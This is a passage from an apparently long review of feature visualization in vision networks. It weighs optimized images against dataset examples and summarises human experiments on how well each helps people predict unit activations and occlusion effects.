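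However, this depends on the penalty R(x). Suppose a weak penalty on detail is 1 for eyes alone and 2 for a whole face. Then f(x) − R(x) is 9 for the eyes and 8 for the face, so the best image shows only eyes. Now suppose the penalty comes from a generative model trained on the same photographs. Eyes without a face are very unlikely under this model, so their penalty might be 6, compared with 1 for a whole face. Then f(x) − R(x) is 4 for the eyes and 9 for the face, so the best image shows a dog's face, although the unit has not changed.

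If the optimized image shows only eyes, then eyes are enough to activate the unit without the rest of the face. Something else might activate it too, so the image does not show that eyes are necessary, and the phrase "isolates the causes" suggests more than the image can support. Real optimized images also tend to contain several recognizable elements and a lot of texture, and someone still has to find out which of these matter.

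Optimized images can show what causes an activation, and those causes can include things that only happened to appear alongside an object in the training photographs. If a network has learned to treat a muscular arm as evidence of a dumbbell, the arm raises the class score. The arms that Mordvintsev and colleagues found in their optimized images of dumbbells may therefore accurately show what the network uses, even though an arm is not part of a dumbbell.

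*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face. It gives two reasons to doubt that optimized images can show which one the unit responds to. The regularizer may affect how faithfully the image shows the cause of the activation, and knowing where a function has its maximum is generally not enough to describe the function.

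Researchers can also use methods other than optimization to separate a cause from the features that usually appear with it. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe the same problem with a unit that might respond to planes or to planes in the sky. They say that researchers can reduce it by looking at labelled regions within the photographs instead of whole photographs. In the invented example, a researcher could also cover one dog's eyes and measure the activation again, which creates an image from the last row of the table without optimization. The argument for optimization is therefore strongest against the simplest form of dataset search, in which a person only looks at the top photographs.

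### Questions that no photograph answers

Olah and colleagues also claim that optimized images offer more flexibility. A researcher can use them to study how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, or how a feature develops during training. A fixed collection of photographs may not contain the images needed to answer such questions.

*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) describes pairs of units in InceptionV1 that are rarely active together on ImageNet photographs. The photographs may not combine the two features, just as an elephant made of broccoli can be drawn but is hard to find in a dataset. Or the network may be unable to activate both units at once. For example, if one unit computed x and the other −x, no image could make both positive.

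To tell these cases apart, Hamblin and colleagues optimized images for chosen combinations. The two activations form a vector y, and the desired combination is a vector h = (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 45°, for example, both units should be equally active. The objective is

C = (y · h)ᵖ⁺¹ / (‖y‖ · ‖h‖)ᵖ, with p = 4

which equals the dot product of y and h multiplied by the fourth power of their cosine similarity. The dot product rewards strong activations, and the cosine similarity rewards the right proportions. At 45°, an image that fully activates one unit and leaves the other at zero, y = (1, 0), scores only about 0.18. An image with y = (0.7, 0.7) scores about 0.99. Hamblin and colleagues ran the optimization for 60 angles, with five random starts for each.

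In the early layer conv2d2, the most negatively correlated pair of units responded to gratings in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely activated both units, and optimization could barely do so either. Another pair was also negatively correlated on photographs, but optimization could activate both units more easily. Two other pairs had correlations of about zero. In the first, increasing one unit's activation lowered the highest activation the other could reach. In the second, both units could be highly active at once. Correlations on photographs were therefore not enough to determine which combinations were possible.

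The study covered a few pairs, selected for their correlations, and a failed search does not prove that no suitable image exists. Hamblin and colleagues also depended on photographs, using ImageNet activations to choose the pairs and to show which combinations occur in practice.

### Variety and the range of activations

Dataset examples are used alongside optimized images because optimization usually produces one extreme image. Olah and colleagues point out that even a genuine example of what a unit responds to can mislead by showing only one facet of it.

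A second invented example shows how. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers:

f = max(1.0 × fur, 0.7 × car)

where "fur" and "car" measure from 0 to 1 how clearly each is present. In an image of noise, both might be 0.02, so the two terms are 0.02 and 0.014. The gradient passes only through the larger term, so each step adds fur and ignores the car. The optimization ends with an image of pure fur and an activation of 1.0, and nothing in it suggests that the unit also responds to cars.

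A different random start, with 0.02 for fur and 0.05 for car, gives terms of 0.02 and 0.035, so the search climbs towards a car with an activation of 0.7. But a researcher who keeps only the image with the highest activation will discard the car image, because the fur image reaches 1.0. A diversity term can help, but only if it rewards a different image by more than the 0.3 lost in activation.

In the dataset, clear photographs of cars reach 70% of the maximum activation. If 1,000 photographs of fur exceed that level, the cars begin at rank 1,001, and the top nine photographs show only fur, just like the optimized image. Dataset examples therefore have an advantage over the optimized image only if researchers look further down the ranking.

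*Feature Visualization* shows two optimized images for unit 492 of mixed4a, one for a very negative activation and one for a very positive activation. Between them are four groups of photographs, with minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum activation. Readers can see how the photographs change along this range, which the two optimized images alone would not show.

The photographs also show the unit's normal range of activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that optimized images usually produce much larger activations than natural ones, so an optimized image may show how the unit behaves at a level that no photograph reaches. The image can still be accurate, but researchers have to check whether the same feature matters at ordinary levels.

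### Two units that Olah and colleagues examined

The article's fullest demonstration is unit 143 of mixed4a. Varied optimized images changed the interpretation of this unit from a dog's head to fur, and the dataset photographs were broadly consistent with fur. One photograph showed a spoon, which is important because it has the texture without the animal. This photograph provided the same kind of evidence that the argument credits to optimization. The search that found it was not designed to look for spoons, and a person inventing test images might never have thought of one.

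In contrast, the diverse optimized images for unit 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, so optimization revealed the variety that dataset examples are supposed to reveal. Olah and colleagues conclude from such cases that single units are not necessarily the right parts of a network to interpret. This is a problem for both methods, since a person can correctly describe everything that activates a unit and still not know why the network combines those things.

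Neither demonstration shows how often the methods work this well, because Olah and colleagues chose the units to illustrate their points. Besides unit 55, the article's comparisons of this kind use one unit from mixed5a and six from mixed4a. The article does not report how many units had photographs that misled someone and an optimized image that corrected the mistake, or the reverse. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows all the units from mixed3a to mixed5b, so readers can judge whether the chosen images look typical, but not whether people interpret them correctly. In a 2015 comment collected by Geirhos and colleagues, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte warned that units like the hand-picked ones may be exceptions.

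### Limits of dataset examples

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes. They labeled each unit twice, using annotated photographs from ADE20k and then from Pascal. For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different. Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

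Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's label from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other. This suggests that most of the differences don't come from polysemantic units, which could respond to both pool tables and horses, for example. They suspect the differences come from the datasets' contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The experiment compared automatic labels, which also depend on each dataset's vocabulary, so people looking at the photographs might disagree less often. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a dataset similar to the network's training data.

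Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that dataset examples can also mislead in a language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated one unit were questions about the meaning of songs. In another, they were statements about dated historical events, and a third dataset suggested yet another pattern. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. They also found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of random directions and 80% of single units. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has one meaning, at least in that model. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

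Looking at only the top few examples can also hide evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose that in the earlier example, one in 100 of the photographs with eyes shows a person instead of a dog, and that all these photographs activate the unit about equally. Someone who looks at the top nine has about a 91% chance (0.99⁹) of seeing no person, and so of missing the evidence against the "dog face" hypothesis. The top 500 would contain about five photographs of people.

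O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, demonstrated a related failure with a bias they had introduced themselves. They trained a small convolutional network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the position matched the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network partly learned to use position, but the six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias.

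Six images with scores near zero were more informative. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. This is consistent with being on the left raising the score for "square", since another shape on the left could then score about as high as a square elsewhere. The display is small, and O'Mahony and colleagues knew which bias to look for, so someone without that knowledge might not have noticed it. Still, the display shows that the top images can hide a feature that affects the score. Optimized images offer no obvious remedy, because they focus on the highest scores even more than the top photographs do.

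Automatic methods often have the same limitation. La Rosa and colleagues note that Network Dissection conventionally uses only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations, and they found that changing this cut-off changed the labels. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. They therefore divide a unit's activations into clusters and label each cluster separately.

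Sometimes the training data is not available. A researcher can then search a substitute dataset, but may have no way to choose one similar to the original, and the substitute may contain none of the images that activate a unit most. Plain optimization needs only the network, so it can still suggest what the substitute lacks. Adding a learned prior loses part of this advantage, because the prior depends on a collection of photographs.

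### The conclusion of the article and what it predicts

Olah and colleagues conclude that feature visualization alone will never be enough and that it should be a "building block" used with other tools, not only dataset examples. The unsolved problems they list include how units interact, which units are most meaningful, and how to show all the facets of a feature. Dataset examples from across the activation range help show the facets, but they help much less with the other two problems.

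Later work often uses both methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies directions that stand for named concepts, such as "boat" or "horse", and compares two ways of computing them. In the optimized images, one of these ways appeared to pick up more of the background, such as the water around boats, and the top photographs showed the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that optimized images can be hard to interpret. People who already know the concept may also be too quick to see it in the images, so the agreement between the images and the photographs only modestly supports the finding.

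*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows an optimized image and the top photographs for a suspected spurious feature, then adds photographs that contain the feature but not the object it is associated with. Four ImageNet classifiers wrongly assign these added photographs to the object's class. Because the feature appears without the object, the photographs test on natural images whether the classifiers rely on the feature.

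The 2017 argument implies several predictions, each of which could fail while the others hold:

- People who have seen a unit's optimized images should be better than people who have seen its top photographs at predicting how covering part of an image changes the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues derive this test from the idea that understanding a cause means being able to predict the effect of an intervention.
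- Dataset examples should help people predict which of two ordinary photographs activates a unit more, because the examples come from the same kind of data.
- If the methods make up for each other's weaknesses, a mixture of optimized images and photographs should help more than the same number of images of either kind.
- An optimized image should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of the thing it appears to show. If it does not, the cause of its high activation may differ from the cause in photographs.
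- When researchers already know what a network responds to, for example because they planted a fault in its training data, optimized images should reveal it. They should be most useful where the photographs always show the feature together with something else.
- Photographs should have their greatest advantage for units with several facets or unrelated triggers, provided that people see examples from the whole range of activations.

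## Experiments on predicting which photograph activates a unit

Before 2020, the evidence for optimized images was mostly examples that readers judged by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured whether these images help people predict how a unit responds to photographs. They say they were the first to do this for units inside a network, since earlier experiments on explanation methods had asked people only about a network's final decisions. They included dataset examples as a simple baseline and were surprised to find that these helped people more than the optimized images did.

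### The task

Each question is about one unit. On the right of the screen, the participant sees reference images that activate the unit strongly, and on the left, reference images that activate it as little as possible. (The experimenters read each activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the lowest activations are negative.) Two photographs, called the query images, appear between these groups, one with a high activation and the other with a low one. The participant tries to pick the one with the high activation by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and the program shows the correct answer after every question.

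Someone who only guesses will be right half the time, so the percentages look better than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. The share of correct answers is then

p = k + (1 − k) / 2

and therefore k = 2p − 1. An accuracy of 80% would mean that the participant knew 60% of the answers. Real participants also have hunches, so the formula is only a rough guide.

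Borowski and colleagues made the questions easy to measure how much the images can help at best. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the unit's average activation, then took the low query image from the bottom 20 and the high one from ranks 91 to 110. The reference photographs came from the same two ends of the ranking. A query image appeared among its own references only in a few questions that checked whether participants were paying attention. The ten participants in the first experiment missed only 2 of 180 such checks.

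The experimenters generated the optimized reference images with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, including the diversity term. They ran it once to maximize the channel's average activation and once to minimize it.

### Results on InceptionV1

The ten people in the first experiment were all familiar with convolutional networks. They answered questions about 45 units from all nine Inception modules, with optimized images as references, with photographs, and with no references, giving 450 answers per condition. Without references, they were close to chance. They were right 82% of the time with nine optimized images on each side (±4 percentage points, two standard errors) and 92% of the time with nine photographs on each side (±2). By the formula above, they knew about 64% of the answers with optimized images and 84% with photographs.

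Optimized images still helped participants score far above chance, which would be unlikely if the images reflected the regularizer more than the network, as critics had suspected. But participants found optimized images harder to use than photographs. When they answered correctly, they chose the highest confidence rating much more often with photographs and responded about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

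In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, participants saw either one or nine strongly activating reference images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Photographs did better in all four arrangements. The table gives the results for the sparsest and fullest arrangements, next to those of the first experiment.

| Reference images | Optimized images (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) |
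|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine high, nine low | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment: nine high, nine low | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment: one high | 64 | 73 |

The score for photographs hardly changed between the two experiments, but the score for optimized images fell by ten points under the same setup. The participants and most of the units were different, so photographs' lead could be anywhere from about 10 to about 20 points.

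Going from a single image to the full set of 18 added 18 points for photographs and 8 for optimized images. One possible reason is that people can look for what several photographs have in common, whereas the diversity term can add unrelated details to a set of optimized images. Borowski and colleagues suspect that this term, and settings that were not adjusted to individual layers, spoiled some of their optimized images. Papers often print just one optimized image per unit, so the 64% figure is also a reason for caution when reading published work.

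Weakly activating reference images tended to help too. Several participants said that these images were important to their decisions, and that a question became trivial once they recognized which photograph belonged with these images. A later control experiment showed that this strategy complicates the interpretation of the task.

### Experts, hand-picked units and individual failures

Ten of the 23 people in the second experiment were familiar with convolutional networks, and most of these experts also knew feature visualization. The other 13 were lay people, and the experimenters told them that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". The two groups' performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both did better with photographs. Experience with the method therefore seems to matter little for this task, although ten experts are too few to rule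 out a modest advantage.

The first experiment also addressed Kriegeskorte's worry that published units are exceptions. Nine of its 45 units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these than on the 36 random units. The difference was not significant for optimized images or photographs separately, but it was when the experimenters analysed both together (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only nine hand-picked units, all from one branch of the Inception modules, but it suggests that the random units were not much harder to interpret than the ones in the article.

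The averages hide large differences between units. For unit 451 of mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimized images, and nine did with photographs. For unit 844 of mixed5b, nine chose correctly with optimized images and four with photographs. In both cases, the reference images that led to more errors were varied and had no obvious common theme. Ten answers per unit are too few to measure such differences precisely, but the two cases are what one would expect if each method sometimes makes up for the other's weakness. Neither experiment tested a mixture of both kinds of image, so they can't show whether people would have done well on both units with a mixed set.

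Another case is harder to reconcile with the argument for optimization, because it involves a simple texture, which optimization should show well. Unit 189 of mixed3a, an early layer, appeared to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The photographs showed this plainly, but the lines in the optimized images seemed to run in random directions. People still got seven of ten right with the optimized images, compared with eight of ten with photographs, so they must have found some other clue. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised by correct answers and could not explain how people had reached them.

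The optimized images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. The experimenters tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization as soon as an image matched the photographs' activation. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable features, so they were not useful as references. With this optimization method, images become readable only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

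Participants' opinions of the optimized images varied more than their scores. Before the questions began, each participant rated how well the images explained a set of photographs for three units, on a scale from −100 to +100. The units were among those highlighted in the 2017 article, which should have favoured high ratings, but the average was close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely. After the second experiment, ratings were significantly higher for only one of the three units. Some participants described the optimized images as exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was the most reliable.

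### Nine networks

All these results come from InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the same task on nine networks, mainly to test whether people understand the units of larger and more accurate networks better. There was reason to expect this, because a network with more units has less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of people.

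The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest included ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design with 89 million. Four others were versions of ResNet-50: the standard one, a wider one, one trained to resist adversarial examples, and one trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The remaining three were DenseNet-201, also convolutional, and two vision transformers.

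The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each network and each kind of reference image, the experimenters kept recruiting until 63 people had passed their quality checks. Each person answered 40 real questions, and 30 people answered a question about each unit. The study covered 767 units and collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks. The checks excluded people who failed the practice questions or questions with obvious answers, finished too quickly or too slowly, or nearly always clicked the same position. Of the 57,310 rejected responses, 10,570 were excluded only because the worker had taken part before. The rejected responses were a large share of the data (43%), but none of the checks depended on whether people answered the real questions correctly.

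Making the optimized images took more work than in the earlier study, because the 2017 settings did not transfer to other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the optimization for at least 2,500 steps and until the gradients stopped shrinking. They then searched for the largest weight on the diversity term with which every optimized image still activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. They made no optimized images for the two vision transformers, because the only available method seemed to them to work largely by adding strong noise until an image happened to activate the unit.

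With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did worse with optimized images on all seven networks that had them. With optimized images, people did significantly better on the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on any other network except InceptionV1, which fits the earlier observation that such networks produce less noise. Photographs were still far more helpful for this ResNet-50.

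None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were slightly harder. Most differences between networks were not significant. The experimenters designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice, so it could have missed a smaller benefit of scale.

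For optimized images, accuracy declined as the networks became better classifiers. A fault in the recipe seems a more likely cause than the units of better classifiers being harder to understand, because the scores for photographs showed no such decline, and Fel and colleagues argue that the 2017 recipe fails on larger, newer networks. However, this study can't separate the two explanations.

The units that people understood well through photographs were not reliably the ones they understood well through optimized images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. A researcher who finds one kind of image unhelpful may therefore have some reason to try the other. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network when people used photographs, but for at most two networks when they used optimized images.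 People who used optimized images also made more errors and usually could not tell which of their answers to doubt.

The experimenters released the responses, along with the query and reference images, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). Each response includes the choice, the confidence rating and the time taken. Human testing is expensive, so they hope the dataset will help others build automatic scores that agree with human answers. Testing all the units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 dollars. In their own first attempts, they found no simple predictor of how easy a unit is for people. Units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image were not reliably easier, and neither were units active on few images.

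### Less extreme photographs

Experiments so far have used the easiest query images available. In the 2023 study, the highly activating photograph ranked between about 181st and 200th among the 1.28 million training images. Few pairs of photographs of practical interest differ so much in activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less extreme query images for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and the one trained on captioned images. The reference images still came from the extremes. At the first level, the high query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which about 12,800 training images exceed. Accuracy with optimized reference images fell close to chance. Accuracy with reference photographs also fell sharply, and fell further when the query images came from the 95th and then the 85th percentile. The experimenters did not test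 optimized images at these two harder levels.

By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but accuracy fell in the same way when the analysis included only those 63. The units that were easiest at first were not especially resistant to this drop, so a high score on the easy questions does not identify units that people understand across the units' whole activation range.

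The harder questions are fair only if a unit responds to the same thing at its highest activations and at lower ones. Otherwise the references and the query images would show different things, and no one could be expected to match them. In the units the experimenters checked, the activations form one smooth hump that tapers off, with no separate peak at the top. The experimenters infer that the references and the query images belong to the same kind of behaviour.

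The inference is weaker than it looks. The invented unit from the previous section reaches 1.0 for fur and 0.7 for cars. Photographs vary in how clearly they show fur or cars, so the activations for each would spread out and overlap, and the combined distribution could easily have a single smooth peak. The top photographs would still show only fur, while many of the query images at the 99th percentile might show cars. Facets of this kind could cause some of the drop in accuracy. Participants might do better if they saw references from across the whole range, but the experiment did not test this.

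In either case, the result limits what can be claimed for both methods. The top nine photographs, or nine optimized images, help people recognize other photographs with extreme activations. They help much less with photographs that activate the unit clearly but not exceptionally, and for those the optimized images gave almost no help.

### Whether the questions favour photographs

Photographs might have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, people who want an explanation of a network mostly want to know how it behaves on real images, so these are the right images to ask about. Second, supporters of optimization have claimed that it shows more precisely what a unit responds to because it isn't restricted to natural images. If so, that precision should also help people answer questions about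 photographs.

The advantage could come from content that the reference photographs share with the correct query image. A general photographic look can't explain it, because both query images have that look. In the earlier example, a unit responds only to eyes, and every eye in the dataset belongs to a dog. If the query images show another dog and a building, a participant whose references were nine dogs' faces picks the dog and is scored correct, even if they are wrong about what the unit responds to. A participant whose reference images show only eyes has the right idea but must notice two small eyes in a photograph of a whole dog.

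Knowing what usually appears with a feature therefore helps in this task as much as knowing the feature itself. The first reply is convincing if the aim is to predict activations on similar photographs, where correlations are useful. It doesn't show whether people have understood what causes the activation. The experiments in the next section test this by covering part of a photograph.

The second reply is only partly convincing. Knowing a feature more precisely should help, but perhaps less than having seen the whole scene before. Optimized images could therefore be more precise despite the high score of photographs, but that score is not evidence that they are.

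The experiments also favoured photographs because, in both studies, the references and query images came from the same collection, which was part of the dataset used to train most of the networks or a close match to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that changing the dataset often changes the apparent meaning of a unit. Dataset examples may therefore be less useful than these scores suggest for someone who has to search a substitute dataset or wants to predict activations on a different kind of image. Optimized images don't depend on a collection in this way, but neither study tested whether this is an advantage.

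### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a different fault in the task. A participant can answer correctly by knowing only what a unit does not respond to. In one of their examples, the weakly activating references and one of the query images show corn. The participant can rule out the corn and choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

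To measure the effect, they reran the task for two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about the unit, so people who relied only on the strongly activating references should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people gave 2,480 answers for ResNet-50 and got 60.0% right, and 46 people gave 1,840 answers for the vision transformer and got 53.6% right. Both results are significantly above chance.

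This matters most when comparing networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% with photographs and the vision transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with 27, reversing their order. Another possible correction is to divide each gain by the most that network could have gained above its baseline, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for the transformer. Both networks then come out at about 57%. The three-point difference in the original scores therefore probably means little.

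Elimination casts less doubt on the finding that photographs help people more than optimized images do. In the second experiment on InceptionV1, some questions showed only strongly activating references, so participants had no weakly activating ones to help them eliminate an answer. They still scored higher with photographs, at 73% compared with 64% for optimized images when shown a single image. But elimination could account for part of photographs' larger advantage in the full arrangement, if weakly activating photographs make elimination easier than weakly activating optimized images do. A control with optimized images would show how much of the 82% or 72% score for those images came from elimination, but Colin and colleagues used only photographs.

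They then dropped the two-photograph task for their main study, which covers six vision transformers. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants to questions about directions that sparse autoencoders had found. Some questions asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where the feature appears, and others asked them to describe the feature in their own words. Neither task included a second photograph, so participants could not answer by elimination. Every question came with an optimized image made with MACO, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heat maps that marked the active regions.

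Like the 2023 study, this one found that more capable networks are not easier to understand. Large general-purpose models such as DINOv2 and CLIP scored below an ordinary classifier of the same size trained with labels. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but came last in the clicking task. Because everyone saw all three kinds of explanation together, the study did not measure how much, if at all, the optimized image helped. The study is larger in several respects than the one on InceptionV1, but it does not repeat that study's comparison, and there does not appear to be a full replication from 2025 or 2026.

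### VITAL's two user studies

Both comparisons with photographs used versions of the 2017 method. Images from newer methods look clearer, so they might narrow the gap. Görgün and colleagues ran two studies with people to test VITAL, which generates images to match the activations of real ones.

In the first, 58 volunteers filled in an online form with three parts:

1. They saw the name of a class and rated how well images from different methods showed it, from 1 to 5. There were ten classes.
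2. They saw real image patches that strongly activate a unit inside the network, and rated how well the optimized images from VITAL and MACO matched them. There were ten units.
3. They described an optimized image of a class in their own words, without knowing the class. Each person answered nine of these questions. For any given class, a third of the question sets used VITAL's image, a third MACO's and a third DeepInversion's.

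For the third part, a text encoder was used to compare each description with the true class name. The encoder turns phrases into lists of numbers, which are more similar for phrases with related meanings. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, and the 5th percentile was about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others. VITAL also received far more ratings of 4 and 5 in the first two parts.

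The third part is the most informative because the participants had no hint about the answer. It shows that people can tell what VITAL's class images depict. The second part is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated VITAL's images against the same kind of patches that the method uses as references. A high rating doesn't show that people learn anything from the image that they couldn't learn from the patches.

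The second study had 42 participants and tested four class units and nine units inside a ResNet50. As in the MACO paper, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and predicted which copy activated the unit more. The last column gives the average confidence for the inner units, out of 3.

| Method | Class units (% correct) | Inner units (% correct) | Confidence, inner units |
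|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 90.48 | 87.30 | 2.05 |
| MACO | 92.86 | 88.89 | 2.14 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | – | – |
| VITAL | 100 | 95.24 | 2.43 |

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Going by the study's design, each method received 42 answers about class units, so one answer changes a score by 2.4 percentage points, and VITAL beat MACO by only three answers. For the inner units, each method received 126 answers, and 120 were correct for VITAL, 112 for MACO and 110 for the 2017 recipe. This is some evidence in VITAL's favour, but it comes from only nine units. Every method also scored so high that the questions must have been fairly easy. The scores can't be compared with the 82% and 92% on InceptionV1, because the task, the network and the units were all different.

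Neither of VITAL's studies tests dataset examples as an alternative explanation. In the first, photographs are the standard of comparison, and in the second, every participant relies on an optimized image. The human study of MACO also appears to omit this test, since *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists its conditions as the 2017 recipe, MACO with and without its transparency mask, and no image. These studies can rank methods of making optimized images, but they can't show whether any method explains units as well as photographs do. A photograph condition would have been easy to add for VITAL's inner units, since the top patches were already available.

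## Experiments on predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. In the invented example of a unit that responds to eyes, covering a dog's eyes lowers the activation from 10 to 0, and covering its snout changes nothing. Someone who has concluded only that the unit responds to dogs' faces can't predict which of the two will lower the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues based an experiment on this idea in 2021, prompted by comments from reviewers and audiences on the photograph-prediction study. According to them, no one had tested people's understanding of single units this way before.

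Both query images in the new task show the same scene, so knowing what usually surrounds a feature helps participants less than it did when they chose between two different photographs.

### The task

The participant sees a photograph that activates the unit strongly and, below it, two copies of the photograph, each with a square patch over a different part. Next to them are nine reference images. The participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more and give a confidence rating from 1 to 3. The instructions describe the task as choosing the image a machine would favour and don't mention activations.

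The patch measures 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the photograph's width and about 16% of its area, and its colour is the average of the pixels it hides. One copy of the photograph has the patch where it lowers the activation most, and the other has it where it does so least. The two patches can overlap. To make the questions as clear as possible, the experimenters took the query photographs from the top of each unit's ranking and the reference photographs from the ranks just below.

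They tested 18 randomly chosen units of InceptionV1, two from each of its nine modules, all of which had also been part of the first photograph-prediction experiment. There were five reference conditions:

| Condition | What the participant sees | Crowd workers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no reference images | 60 |
| Optimized | nine images made with the 2017 recipe, including its diversity term | 67 |
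| Photographs | nine strongly activating photographs | 66–67 |
| Mixed | five photographs and four optimized images | 66–67 |
| Blurred | nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit | 66–67 |

Two experts, who were the study's first authors, and 323 crowd workers completed more than 12,000 trials. The results use 7,350 of these, from the experts and from 50 workers per condition who passed all the quality checks. Each worker saw only one condition and answered 18 real questions without feedback, so each condition has 900 crowd answers, or 50 per unit.

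### No advantage for optimized images

Optimized images helped a little. The 67% in the table has a margin of error of ±4 percentage points (two standard errors). The paper's abstract gives 68%, but the difference is too small to matter. Participants knew about 20% of the answers without references and about 34% with optimized images, according to the formula from the previous section, k = 2p − 1.

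People did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference images than with none, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from one another. This contradicts the prediction that optimized images should help people more than photographs when the question is about causes. Geirhos and colleagues cite the study as a second one showing that photographs are easier to interpret, but it found no significant difference between photographs and optimized images.

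Photographs therefore lost the advantage they had in the earlier task. Zimmermann and colleagues had repeated that task online with 260 workers, partly to check that crowd workers produce usable data. The workers were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with optimized images. Much of that advantage may have come from scenery shared by the references and the correct query image, which doesn't help in the occlusion task because both query images are copies of one photograph. The occlusion task may also be so hard that it hides real differences between the two kinds of reference. The two experiments aren't enough to test these explanations, because they also differed in their units and in how well people could guess without references.

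Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores. Workers took about 4 to 9 seconds per question, and longer when they had references to look at. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers.

### Showing both kinds of image together

The mixed condition is the most direct test of the advice to look at optimized images and dataset examples together. The experimenters thought it might produce the best scores because it combines the supposed precision of optimized images with the familiarity of photographs, and they noted that researchers commonly look at both. Scores were not measurably higher with the mixture than with nine images of either kind alone.

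The experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain of 15 points, but it could easily have missed a gain of three or four. If two conditions each have a margin of about ±4 points, the difference between them has a margin of roughly √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points.

The total number of images stayed at nine, so participants in the mixed condition saw fewer photographs than those in the photograph condition. This comparison suits the question of whether a mixture is better than the same number of images of one kind. It doesn't show the effect of adding nine optimized images to nine photographs, which is closer to what a researcher would do.

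A mixed set can also make up for the failures of one kind of image only on units where the other kind works better. Suppose photographs gave 90% accuracy on half of the units and 50% on the rest, and optimized images did the reverse. Each kind would average 70%, but a mixed set could reach 90% if people relied on the more helpful images for each unit. In the actual results, accuracy varied a lot between units but was similar in all five conditions for most of them, so there were few failures that mixing could have corrected.

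People's individual answers give a hint about how they used the mixture. The experimenters measured agreement between pairs of participants with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

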